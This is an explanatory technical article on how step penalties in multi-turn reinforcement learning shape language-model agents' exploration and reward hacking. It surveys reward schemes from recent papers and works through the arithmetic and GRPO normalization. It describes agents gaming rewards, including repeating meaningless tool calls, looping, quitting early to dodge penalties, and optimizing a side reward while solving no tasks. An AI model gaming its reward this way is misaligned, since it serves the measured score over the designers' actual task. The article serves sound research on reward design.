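# Step penalties in multi-turn reinforcement learning of language models: effects on exploration and reward hacking

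## What is a step penalty, and which ones are in use?

A step penalty is a small negative reward that an agent receives each time it acts. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided only by numerical rewards. Designers usually combine the penalty with a much larger reward for finishing the task, so the shorter of two successful attempts scores higher. Step penalties were in use before language models. Textbook maze problems, for example, often subtract one point per move so that the shortest route to the exit scores highest.

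Researchers have since applied step penalties to large language models that work through a task in many exchanges with a computer, such as searching the rooms of a text game or buying a shirt in a simulated web shop. In such tasks, many of the model's actions serve to gather information. The model has to open a cupboard to find out what is in it, and a penalty on every action applies to that one too. A penalty meant to discourage dawdling may therefore also discourage searching and checking. How much it does so depends partly on what exactly is penalized and how large the reward for success is.

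### One episode

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete run of ten commands from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. The task is to heat an egg and put it on a countertop. The environment opens with an *observation*, a paragraph that lists the furniture in the room. The model responds with some reasoning and then one command between tags, "go to fridge 1". The environment executes the command and returns the next observation, that the fridge is closed. The model opens it and finds a bowl, a pan, a plate and a potato. It tries countertop 1, where there is no egg either, and then countertop 2, where there are three. It takes one, goes to the microwave, opens it, heats the egg, goes back to countertop 1 and puts the egg down.

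Such a run is an *episode*. An *action* is one command that the environment executes, and a *turn* is one model response together with the environment's reply. Each turn in this run contains one action because the prompt asks for one command per response, but in other set-ups a response may contain several. The *return* is the sum of all rewards in the episode. Feng and colleagues give a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, and deduct 0.1 for each invalid action. The environment executed all ten commands in this run, so nothing is deducted and the return is 10.

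The reward of 10 is a *terminal reward*, meaning that it arrives at the end of the episode. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses only a terminal reward, which it assigns to the last token (word fragment) the model writes in the interaction. Every earlier token gets zero. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) instead assign a reward to the last token of each turn. A step penalty needs per-turn rewards like these if it is to be assigned to the turn that incurred it.

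The model that picks the commands is the *policy*. After each batch of episodes, the training algorithm makes the responses from the better-scoring episodes more probable and those from the worse-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then generates the next batch. Feng and colleagues use batches of 128 episodes and repeat this process 150 times. The update applies only to text the model wrote; Wang and Ammanabrolu, for instance, mask out the environment's text.

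A hypothetical step penalty of 0.1 per action would lower the egg run's return from 10 to 9. A run that went straight to countertop 2 would have needed seven actions and returned 9.3, but the agent would have needed luck to do this because the opening observation lists the furniture and not its contents. The 0.3 difference is the penalty for the three extra actions spent searching places that had no eggs.

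Those three extra actions are *information gathering*, actions within one episode that reveal facts the agent needs. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) treat it as a separate skill in *LMRL Gym*, a set of eight language tasks for multi-turn training, and observe that even the best models of that time rarely asked clarifying questions. *Training exploration* is the variety of behaviour that a policy tries across training episodes. A policy that opens every cupboard in the same order in every episode gathers plenty of information but hardly explores, while one that commits to a different random cupboard each time explores widely but gathers little information. A step penalty could affect either without affecting the other, and a drop in episode length does not show which one changed.

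*Reward shaping* means adding rewards to the task's own reward to guide learning, and a step penalty is one of its simplest forms. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the task the designer intended. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) illustrates both, using a per-turn bonus instead of a penalty. Its reward is +1 for success and -1 for failure, plus 0.1 for every turn with a valid tool call. The paper notes that an uncapped bonus would encourage the model to repeat meaningless calls, so it caps the total bonus at 1. Leaving aside a small format reward, a failed run therefore scores at most 0, however many valid calls it makes, and a successful run scores at least 1. A step penalty creates the opposite risk, that the model will do too little.

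### PPO and GRPO

Most of the training runs behind the reward schemes below use PPO (proximal policy optimization), GRPO (group relative policy optimization), or a close variant. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return still to come from a given point. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the policy's average result from that point. PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage, lowers it for the rest, and clips the change so that one batch cannot move the policy very far. GRPO has no critic. It runs the same task several times, eight in Feng and colleagues' experiments, and compares each attempt's return with the group's average, scaled by the group's spread.

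The choice of algorithm affects which tokens a penalty reaches. In GRPO as described in *RAGEN*, a training system for language-model agents (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), every token of an episode receives the same advantage. Ten penalties of 0.1 become a single deduction of 1.0 from the return, and the action that found the egg gets the same advantage as the one that opened the wrong fridge. The penalty then discourages long episodes without indicating which step was wasted. Some PPO implementations keep that information. *VETTA*, a PPO-based method (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), places each turn's reward and penalty on the last token of that turn. It also describes a common PPO baseline that loses the information by copying the whole episode's reward to the end of every response.

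### Reward schemes in use

In RAGEN's version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, each action carries a penalty of 0.1. The agent receives a reward of 10 for finishing and 1 for each box on a target, and a penalty of 1 for each box off target. It can take at most ten actions, spread over at most five turns. Wang and colleagues give "efficiency and accuracy" as the aim. The *penalty ratio*, which is the penalty per action divided by the success reward, is 0.1/10, or 0.01, so saving one action is worth as much as raising the probability of success by one percentage point. The total penalty for ten actions is 1.0, a tenth of the reward for finishing.

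RAGEN's Frozen Lake, in which the agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole, has no step penalty. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Both Frozen Lake and Sokoban apply a *format penalty* of 0.1 when the output lacks the required tags. This penalty is a tenth of the success reward in Frozen Lake but only a hundredth in Sokoban, where the success reward is 10.

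Chen and colleagues use nearly the same Sokoban reward as RAGEN, but their model sees a picture of the board, while RAGEN's reads text. Their box terms are one-off, +1 when a box enters a target and -1 when it leaves, a point that RAGEN's description leaves unclear. They also trained a second policy without the step penalty and the box terms, keeping the reward of 10 for completion and the 0.1 penalty for invalid actions. The second policy solved 84.9% of the test boards, against 80.7% for the first. This doesn't establish that the step penalty lowered the success rate, because the two rewards also differ in the box terms, only one policy was trained with each, and the gap is about five boards on a test set of 128.

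Other schemes are *conditional penalties*, which apply only to certain steps. In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) deduct 0.5 for each invalid action in their own version of Frozen Lake, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so two invalid actions cancel out a success. An agent that makes only valid moves is never penalized, however many steps it takes.

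Feng and colleagues use a much smaller penalty, 0.1 against a success reward of 10. They released their code as verl-agent, a framework for training language-model agents, and Chen and colleagues use the same values on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Chen and colleagues describe the 0.1 penalty for invalid actions in Sokoban as "inherited". This suggests, but does not prove, that such values are often copied along with a codebase without being tuned to the task.

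LMRL Gym has the harshest step penalties. Its Maze gives a reward of -1 for every move that does not reach the goal, and its Twenty Questions gives -1 for every question that does not name the hidden object. Success gives 0 and only prevents further penalties, so the penalty ratio is undefined. An agent that names the object on its twentieth and last question scores -19, and one that never names it scores -20. Solving the task at that point therefore improves the score by 1, the same as using one fewer question. Abdulhai and colleagues chose this reward to encourage agents to name the object in as few guesses as possible. The benchmark's text navigation game gives 1 at the goal and has no step penalty.

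*RetroAgent* (2026) uses a more elaborate penalty. The system plans how to make a molecule by working backwards to available building blocks, and it is penalized for calls to a model that proposes single reaction steps. The first 20 calls carry no penalty. Each further call subtracts 0.02 from the reward, up to a cap of 0.3, which a run reaches at 35 calls. A second penalty of the same form applies to routes deeper than 20 reaction steps. Both penalties reduce the reward of 1 for a complete route but not the reward of -1 for failure, so extra calls don't lower the reward of a run that fails.

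*Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) uses both rewards and penalties. The model receives 0.1 for a tool call that works, -0.1 for one that fails, and -0.2 for a format error or an invented tool. It receives 0.2 for declaring itself finished and -0.5 if it reaches the limit of five turns without doing so. Another language model judges the result and gives 1 for a solved task. According to the paper, the limit and the final-turn rewards should encourage "concise solutions". If the components add up, however, a model that solves the task with four working calls receives 1.6, while one that needs a single call receives 1.3. The scheme would then reward extra working calls as long as the model finishes within the limit.

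| Scheme | What costs the agent something | Charge | Success reward | Limit per episode | Penalty ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Sokoban | every action | 0.1 | 10, plus 1 per box on target | 10 actions in 5 turns | 0.01 |
| Wang and colleagues, Frozen Lake | no step charge | 0 | 1 | 10 actions in 5 turns | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues, Sokoban with dense reward | every action (one per turn) | 0.1 | 10, plus 1 per box entering a target | 15 turns | 0.01 |
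| Abdulhai and colleagues, Maze | every move short of the goal | 1 | 0 | 100 moves | undefined |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, Twenty Questions | every question that misses | 1 | 0 | 20 questions | undefined |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, Wordle | every guess before the final one | 1 | 0 | 6 guesses | undefined |
| *RetroAgent* | every model call after the 20th | 0.02, at most 0.3 in all | 1 | none given with the reward | 0.02 |
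| Feng and colleagues, ALFWorld | invalid actions | 0.1 | 10 | 50 steps | 0.01 |
| Feng and colleagues, WebShop | invalid actions | 0.1 | 10 | 15 steps | 0.01 |
| Chen and colleagues, ScienceWorld (text-based science tasks) | format errors | 0.01 | 10 | 50 turns | 0.001 |
| Dilkes and colleagues, Frozen Lake | invalid actions | 0.5 | 1 | none given with the reward | 0.5 |
| *Knowledge is Not Enough* | failed calls; format errors and invented tools | 0.1; 0.2 | 1 | 5 turns | 0.1; 0.2 |

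The ratio of a conditional penalty to the reward for success ranges from 0.001 to 0.5, so calling a penalty "small" means very little without knowing that reward. The ratio also assumes that the reward for failure is zero. In *RetroAgent* it is −1, so the reward for success is about two points higher than for failure, and an extra call matters about half as much as the ratio of 0.02 suggests.

The limit on episode length also affects training, with or without a step penalty. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a small model on quests in TextWorld, a text adventure game, that take at least four steps to solve. The model reached 55% success with at most 6 steps per episode and 88% with at most 16. A limit adds no penalty for early steps but makes steps beyond it impossible, so schemes with the same step penalty still differ if their limits do.

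### Actions, turns, calls and tokens

Suppose a Sokoban board takes five pushes to solve. A penalty of 0.1 per action totals 0.5, whether the model writes five responses with one push each or one response with all five. A penalty of 0.1 per turn totals 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The model can therefore reduce a per-turn penalty, but not a per-action penalty, by putting more moves into each response, even if it doesn't solve the puzzle in fewer moves.

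RAGEN allows up to five actions in a response, and the environment returns the next observation only after all of them have run, so an agent that packs actions together must choose later moves by predicting what the earlier ones did. Sokoban is deterministic, so a competent planner loses nothing by this. In RAGEN's Frozen Lake, a move goes in the intended direction only one time in three, and five moves in a row all go as intended once in 243 attempts on average. A per-turn penalty there would give the agent an incentive to pack moves together even though it can't see where each one takes it.

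Packing several actions into one turn is not bad in itself. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of actions allowed per turn, Sokoban success rose from 12% with one action to 34% with six, then fell to 22% with seven. Part of the rise may come from having more moves, since five turns of one action allow only five moves to solve the board. In set-ups like Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld, where each response holds a single command, a penalty per turn is the same as a penalty per action.

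A penalty on tool calls does not penalize anything the model does between them. A model can reduce its penalty by reasoning for longer before each call, which the designer may have wanted, or by answering from memory, which the designer may not have wanted. *RetroAgent* partly prevents the latter with two other penalties. A completed route loses 0.05 for every turn that contains a tool error or no valid call, which is 2.5 times the penalty for an excess call. A run that never makes a valid call scores -1.5, the lowest possible score.

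A token penalty depends on how much the model writes rather than how many actions it takes. Dilkes and colleagues deduct nothing for a response of up to 180 tokens, then an amount that rises steadily to 0.5 at 200 tokens. Ten responses of 170 tokens therefore incur no penalty, while one response of 200 tokens loses half the reward for a success. This pushes the model to reason more briefly before each action but gives it little reason to take fewer actions.

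The effect of a conditional penalty depends a good deal on how easily the agent can avoid the condition. Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld prompt lists every admissible command at every turn, including "look" and "inventory". A model that copies from the list is never penalized, even if it spends all 50 steps looking around. Wang and Ammanabrolu withhold the list, so their agents have to discover by trial and error which commands work. The same 0.1 penalty for an invalid action would penalize that trial and error.

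## When does a step penalty change which behaviour scores best?

Suppose that success gives a reward R, failure gives nothing, and each step costs c. A step here is whatever the scheme charges for, an action or a turn. If a policy succeeds with probability p and takes T steps, where T varies from one episode to the next, its expected return is

pR − cE[T]

where E[T] is the average number of steps. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones in this formula, which matches common practice. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of training methods, report that nearly all frameworks for training language models leave discounting off, although a discount would also favour shorter episodes.

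If every episode has the same length, the penalty lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so it can't change which one scores best. An agent that must play ten turns, with a penalty of 0.1 per turn, loses 1.0 whatever it does. The ranking can change only if the agent's behaviour affects the episode's length, and with language models it usually does. Yang and colleagues point out that in classic reinforcement learning the environment typically determines when an episode ends, while a language model determines when its own response is complete. They are writing about tokens within one response, but a multi-turn agent has similar control if it can solve the task sooner or declare itself finished.

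A step penalty favours persistence when failing takes many actions, and giving up when the agent can fail quickly. In RAGEN's Sokoban, leaving out the rewards for individual boxes, solving the board in five actions returns 9.5, and failing after all ten permitted actions returns −1.0. The difference is 10.5, compared with 10 without the penalty, so the penalty slightly increases the advantage of success. If the agent could instead abandon the board after one action, that failure would return −0.1 and the difference would shrink to 9.6.

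### When continuing is worth the cost

Consider an agent that is partway through a task and can stop at no cost. It has already incurred the penalties for its earlier steps, so they don't affect the choice. Taking n further steps, with probability p of success at the end, adds pR − cn to the return. This is positive only if

p > cn/R.

With a penalty of 0.1 per step, ten more steps reduce the total reward by 1.0. If the success reward is 10, taking those steps raises the expected total reward when the chance of success exceeds 10%. If the success reward is 1, taking them can't raise it, because even certain success would only offset the penalty.

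Penalising failure lowers the threshold. If failure carries a penalty of F, and stopping counts as failure, the agent should continue when p exceeds cn/(R + F). With rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure, the ten steps in the example become worth taking when the probability of success is above 50%.

The simple rule assumes that the agent is penalised for all n steps even when the plan fails early, so it can overstate the penalty for searching. In the egg-heating run from ALFWorld, seven actions remained after the agent had looked in the fridge and on countertop 1. Suppose each action carries a penalty of 0.1. If the agent had to commit to all seven, it would need a 7% chance of finding an egg on countertop 2 when the reward for success is 10, or a 70% chance when the reward is 1. But one action is enough to see whether there is an egg there, and if the agent can then quit, a failed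 search loses only 0.1. Assuming that the agent completes the task whenever it finds an egg, the thresholds fall to about 1% and 25%.

The probability in these formulas is the current policy's chance of success, which may be low early in training. With ten steps to go and a success reward of 10, a policy that succeeds in 5% of its attempts loses 0.5 on average by trying, while one that succeeds in 50% gains 4. Quitting therefore scores better for the first policy, even if more practice would have raised its success rate to 50%. Whether language models learn to quit in this situation has to be tested by experiment.

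### Reliability against speed

The penalty can also change the ranking of two policies that both make a serious attempt. Suppose a careful policy succeeds 90% of the time in 9 steps, a quick one succeeds 80% of the time in 3 steps, and the penalty is 0.1 per step. The penalty then moves the quick policy ahead of the careful one.

| Policy | Success rate | Steps | Expected return, R = 10 | Expected return, R = 1 |
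|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Quick | 80% | 3 | 7.7 | 0.5 |
| Quits at once | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The careful policy scores higher than the quick one when the reward for success is 10, but lower when it is 1. At a reward of 1, the careful policy scores no better than a policy that does nothing, even though it solves nine tasks in ten. The ranking switches at a reward of 6, where the careful policy's extra ten percentage points of success add 0.6 to its average score, which equals the penalty for its six extra steps.

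More generally, the slower policy scores higher if it raises the probability of success by more than the penalty ratio times its extra steps. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy scores higher, so a penalty of 0.1 with a success reward of 10 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.01 with a reward of 1. In RAGEN's Sokoban, where the ratio is 0.01, six extra actions must raise the success rate by more than 6 percentage points. With the same 0.1 penalty in RAGEN's Frozen Lake, where success is worth 1, they would have to raise it by more than 60 points.

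The same arithmetic limits how much success the best policy can give up. If no episode can exceed N steps, taking fewer steps can raise one policy's return over another's by at most cN. The policy with the highest penalized return therefore has a success rate no more than cN/R below the highest achievable rate. For RAGEN's Sokoban, again without the box rewards, that is 10 percentage points. For a task with a 50-step limit and the same c/R, it is 50 points, which is a weak guarantee. The bound applies only to the policy with the highest penalized return, and training may end with a worse one.

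### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out what form an added reward must have so that it can never change the best policy. They traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that lack this form. Klassen's (2016) slides of the same title illustrate the problem with a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

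Klassen illustrates this with a short row of states in which every step gives −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal makes a step forward worth +2, while a step back is still worth −1. The agent can then go forward and back forever, gaining 1 each time. Deducting 3 for each step back removes this loophole, because the round trip then totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

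The theorem generalizes this repair. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an additional reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, equal to 1 when there is no discounting. Every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and the reverse is true as well. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment. A step penalty may therefore be harmless in a particular environment, but the theorem gives no general assurance of it.

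The proof needs only a few lines of algebra. Let Q\*(s, a) be the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, by which Q\*(s, a) is the expected value of the immediate reward r plus γ times the highest Q\* in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right. The result is

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

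where the maximum is over the next action a′. This is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. Shaping has lowered the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so whichever action was best is still best. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any fixed policy, which means that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version that is easier to apply to complete episodes. Without discounting, the shaping rewards add up to the potential of the final state minus the potential of the first, because the agent gains the potential of every state in between on arrival and loses it on departure. Only the final state's potential can affect the ranking of policies, since they all start in the same state but can end in different ones.

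Grześ shows how this can go wrong in an example with two exits. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Starting from a state with zero potential, and again without discounting, the agent scores 1,000 by taking the exit with no reward and 110 by taking the other. The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if it stops only because it has reached its step limit.

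### The missing refund

A potential can depend on the number of steps taken so far. If it is −ct after t steps and there is no discounting, it falls by c at every step, so the shaping reward is −c, the same as a step penalty. Because the potential must be zero at the end, the agent also receives cT when the episode ends after T steps, which cancels the total penalty.

Suppose each step deducts 0.1 from the reward and the total deduction is refunded at the end of the episode. A five-step success loses and recovers 0.5, a ten-step success loses and recovers 1.0, and both finish with the full success reward. An ordinary step penalty has no refund, so longer episodes lose more reward, and this can change which policy scores best.

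This potential changes with time, and Ng and colleagues considered only potentials that depend on the state. Their result extends straightforwardly to potentials that also depend on time. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, updated in 2025, prove this by working backwards from the last step of a finite episode, and credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with the general result. The proof includes a correction at the final step, which is the refund. The extension may be unnecessary for many language-model agents. If the state is the full transcript, it determines the number of steps, so −ct is an ordinary function of the state.

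Adding the refund would defeat the usual purpose of a step penalty, because a success in 30 steps would score the same as a success in 3 and the agent would have no reason to prefer the shorter one. A designer who wants shorter episodes has to leave some of the deduction in place and check the penalty ratio. Yang and colleagues describe reward shaping as guiding an agent "without substantially altering the optimal policy". A step penalty fits that description only if the ratio is small enough for the task.

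The refund also cancels the penalty completely for an algorithm that uses only the total return, as GRPO often does. The penalties and the refund sum to zero, so the update would be the same as without shaping. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar cancellation. Its method rewards each token according to the probability the model assigns it when the input also includes written guidance for the task. These rewards sum to zero within each step, so summing them over an episode preserves the ranking of episodes but loses the token-level information. The method therefore passes the token rewards to the update separately. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a zero sum alone does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. That guarantee would require a fixed potential defined on states.

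### The nearest exit

In many textbook problems, a step penalty is safe without a refund because the episode can end in only one way. Klassen describes a square grid in which each step has a penalty of 1 and the episode ends only when the agent reaches the opposite corner. Every policy has to reach the same goal, so the best policy gets there in the fewest steps on average. LMRL Gym's Maze is similar, but it also stops after 100 moves.

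Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has a grid four columns wide and three rows high, with one blocked cell and two exits. The exit in the top right corner gives a reward of +1, and the exit directly below it gives −1. Each move that doesn't reach an exit gives −0.04. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time.

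*MDP*, Hahsler's worked implementation of this example, computes the best action in every cell. With a step penalty of 0.04, the best action in the cell directly below the bad exit is to move left and take the long way round to the good exit. This has an expected return of 0.43, compared with −0.70 for moving up into the bad exit.

When the step penalty rises to 1, the bad exit becomes the better choice. Without slips, the agent reaches the good exit in four moves, incurring three penalties and then receiving +1, for a return of −2. The bad exit is one move away and gives a return of −1. The three penalties on the longer route total 3, which is more than the difference of 2 between the exit rewards. With slips included, the return is about −2.7 for moving left and −1.3 for moving up, so the bad exit is still the better choice.

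An agent starting in the bottom left corner makes the same choice only under a harsher penalty. The good exit is five moves away and the bad exit four, so choosing the bad one saves one move. Without slips, the penalty per move would have to exceed 2 to outweigh the difference between the exits' rewards of +1 and −1. The best policy stays the same over a range of penalties, then changes at a threshold. *Making Complex Decisions*, the exercise page for the textbook's chapter, includes the problem of finding all such thresholds for this grid.

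Even the mild penalty of 0.04 can make the bad exit the better choice for an agent that hasn't learned to reach the good one. Hahsler also simulated a randomly chosen policy that never reached either exit and scored −4 in each of 1,000 episodes, the total penalty for 100 moves at 0.04 each. Walking straight into the bad exit would have scored much better. In a text-based shopping task, buying the first shirt that appears would be a comparable exit, because it ends the episode and the penalties even if the shirt is wrong.

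### Reward sign in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert, have met this problem in practice. In the adversarial version, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's actions from the expert's, and the agent gets a higher reward when the discriminator mistakes its actions for the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the sign of this learned reward can matter regardless of how well the agent imitates the expert. Many implementations assign zero reward to everything after the episode ends, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode if its rewards are always positive and by ending it early if they are always negative.

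*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects "survival bias" and "termination bias". A step penalty creates termination bias whenever it outweighs what the agent can still expect to gain.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent with a positive reward might instead return to the first state and repeat the opening move before finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route scores higher only if the reward for the opening move is less than about 2% of the reward for the final move. With a fully trained discriminator, that proportion is about 63%, so the agent scores better by looping than by copying the expert.

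Allowing both positive and negative rewards may not be enough, although *Addressing reward bias* reports that it can overcome both biases. Kostrikov and colleagues found that AIRL, which allows both, tends to produce negative rewards early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell a clumsy agent from the expert. Agents then commonly ended episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of learning to imitate the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues addressed this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that ending an episode no longer automatically had a value of zero.

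These were mostly simulated control tasks with learned rewards, so they don't show how often a language model would respond to a fixed penalty in the same way. The bias can also be mistaken for skill. Kostrikov and colleagues note that an always-negative reward can give good results even without expert demonstrations if the task happens to favour finishing quickly.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair designed to expose a bias towards stopping early. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards stopping does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task, so testing only on tasks where a quick finish is correct would miss the bias.

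## Why can a small penalty dominate a training update?

The penalty ratio determines which policy has the highest expected return, but each GRPO update is based on a few attempts at the same task. GRPO compares the attempts' rewards and divides the differences by the rewards' standard deviation. When the attempts differ only in how many actions they took, this rescaling can make the small difference in reward count for as much as the difference between success and failure.

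If attempt i in a group of G has return Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the G returns, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This calculation is called *group normalization*. Because of the division, a task with a success reward of 10 and a task with a success reward of 1 produce advantages of the same size.

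### Four attempts at one board

Suppose the agent fails the same Sokoban board four times, after 6, 8, 10 and 10 actions. If we again leave out the box rewards, RAGEN's penalty of 0.1 per action gives returns of −0.6, −0.8, −1.0 and −1.0, with a mean of −0.85 and a standard deviation of about 0.166. The six-action attempt is 0.25 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.25/0.166, or 1.51. The other advantages are 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The update therefore makes the six-action failure more probable and the ten-action failures less probable.

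A penalty of 0.001 gives the same advantages. The differences between the returns shrink by a factor of 100, but so does the standard deviation. When every attempt fails, each return is −c times the number of actions T, and the formula reduces to

Aᵢ = (mean(T) − Tᵢ) / std(T)

as long as ε is negligible. The penalty c has cancelled out. If ε is one millionth, c would have to fall to about 0.0000006 before the advantages in this example halved.

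If the six-action attempt succeeds instead, its return is 9.4 and the standard deviation rises to about 4.5. The advantages are then 1.73, −0.55, −0.59 and −0.59. Without the penalty, they would be 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure, so the penalty barely changes them.

| Attempts (6, 8, 10 and 10 actions unless stated) | Penalty per action | Returns | GRPO advantages | Return minus group mean |
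|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | 0.1 | −0.6, −0.8, −1.0, −1.0 | 1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90 | 0.25, 0.05, −0.15, −0.15 |
| All fail | 0.001 | −0.006, −0.008, −0.010, −0.010 | 1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90 | 0.0025, 0.0005, −0.0015, −0.0015 |
| Only the first succeeds | 0.1 | 9.4, −0.8, −1.0, −1.0 | 1.73, −0.55, −0.59, −0.59 | 7.75, −2.45, −2.65, −2.65 |
| All succeed | 0.1 | 9.4, 9.2, 9.0, 9.0 | 1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90 | 0.25, 0.05, −0.15, −0.15 |
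| All fail after 10 actions | 0.1 | −1.0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

One extra action lowers an attempt's advantage by 0.60 when all four attempts in the group fail, but by only 0.02 when one succeeds. The advantages are the same when every attempt succeeds as when every attempt fails. In the all-success case, the update favours shorter solutions, as the designer intended.

Groups without a success are common early in training. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 81% of groups of four contain no success, as do 66% of groups of eight and 44% of groups of sixteen. Each of these groups affects the policy about as strongly as a group with a success. The absolute values of the four advantages sum to 3.6 in the all-failure example and 3.5 in the example with one success. Even with a penalty ratio of 0.01, the advantages in most groups of four would depend only on the number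 of actions at this stage.

The effect is strongest in groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that dividing by the group's standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. If both attempts fail but one ends an action sooner, the shorter attempt gets an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1, the same as if one had succeeded and the other had failed.

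What the policy learns from such groups depends on how an attempt can fail. In ALFWorld, failed attempts normally run to the step limit, so they receive the same penalty and it favours none of them over the others. In WebShop, a quick wrong purchase would have a higher advantage than a slow one. In RAGEN's Sokoban, an attempt that fails after six actions has presumably used up its five turns. If so, the penalty would favour putting fewer moves in each response, leaving the agent fewer moves to solve the board.

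### Algorithms without the division

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The last column of the table shows its advantages. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average return of the other attempts, which makes every advantage in a group of four a third larger than in Dr. GRPO. With either method, the lone success in the table has an advantage 31 times that of the six-action failure in the all-failure group. Reducing the penalty from 0.1 to 0.001 also reduces its influence among failures by a factor of 100, but doesn't change the direction of that influence, because a short failure still scores better than a long one.

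REINFORCE++ divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group. Small differences among failures then stay small as long as some attempts in the batch succeed. If every attempt in the batch fails, the size of the penalty cancels out as it does in GRPO.

PPO's critic, by contrast, can learn to predict the penalty, which keeps most of it out of the advantages. Suppose the agent is stuck on a Sokoban board with four actions left. If the critic predicts four more penalties of 0.1, those actions turn out no worse than predicted, so their advantages are close to zero. If the critic is inaccurate, some of the penalty stays in the advantages, but on the scale of the original rewards. Many PPO implementations then rescale advantages across the batch, and the same exception applies as for REINFORCE++ when nothing in the batch succeeds.

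The optimizer can undo part of the difference between these methods. RAGEN uses Adam, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. A batch with tiny gradients changes the parameters little if larger gradients came shortly before. But if the agent keeps failing for long enough, Adam adapts to the smaller gradients and takes larger steps again. Removing the division therefore helps most when the agent succeeds at least occasionally.

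RAGEN's experiments compare PPO and GRPO, but they can't isolate the effect of the step penalty. PPO performed better and collapsed later in Sokoban, which has a step penalty, while GRPO was more stable in Frozen Lake, which has none. We would expect this pattern if group normalization amplified the penalty. But PPO also did better in RAGEN's bandit task, which lasts a single turn, so there are no turns to save. Wang and colleagues also offer another explanation for Frozen Lake, which is that its random slips make the value of a position hard to estimate and so put PPO's critic at a disadvantage.

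### Experiments with other small rewards

There appears to be no published experiment that compares training with and without a step penalty, both with group normalization and without it. The closest test is in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), which uses a small reward for prediction. Wang trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld with a reward of 10 for success. At each step, the model predicted features of the next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible, and received 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. These changes largely cancel over an episode, so the prediction reward can add or subtract at most 0.1 in total.

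A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this small reward averaged 1.0% success over its last six evaluations, compared with 49.5% for the same model trained without it. By the end of training, the model with the reward predicted its observations perfectly but used all 50 steps and solved no tasks. Reducing the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't help. With all three values, success ended at 0% or 1%, and the largest advantages in all-failure groups were between about 7 and 9.

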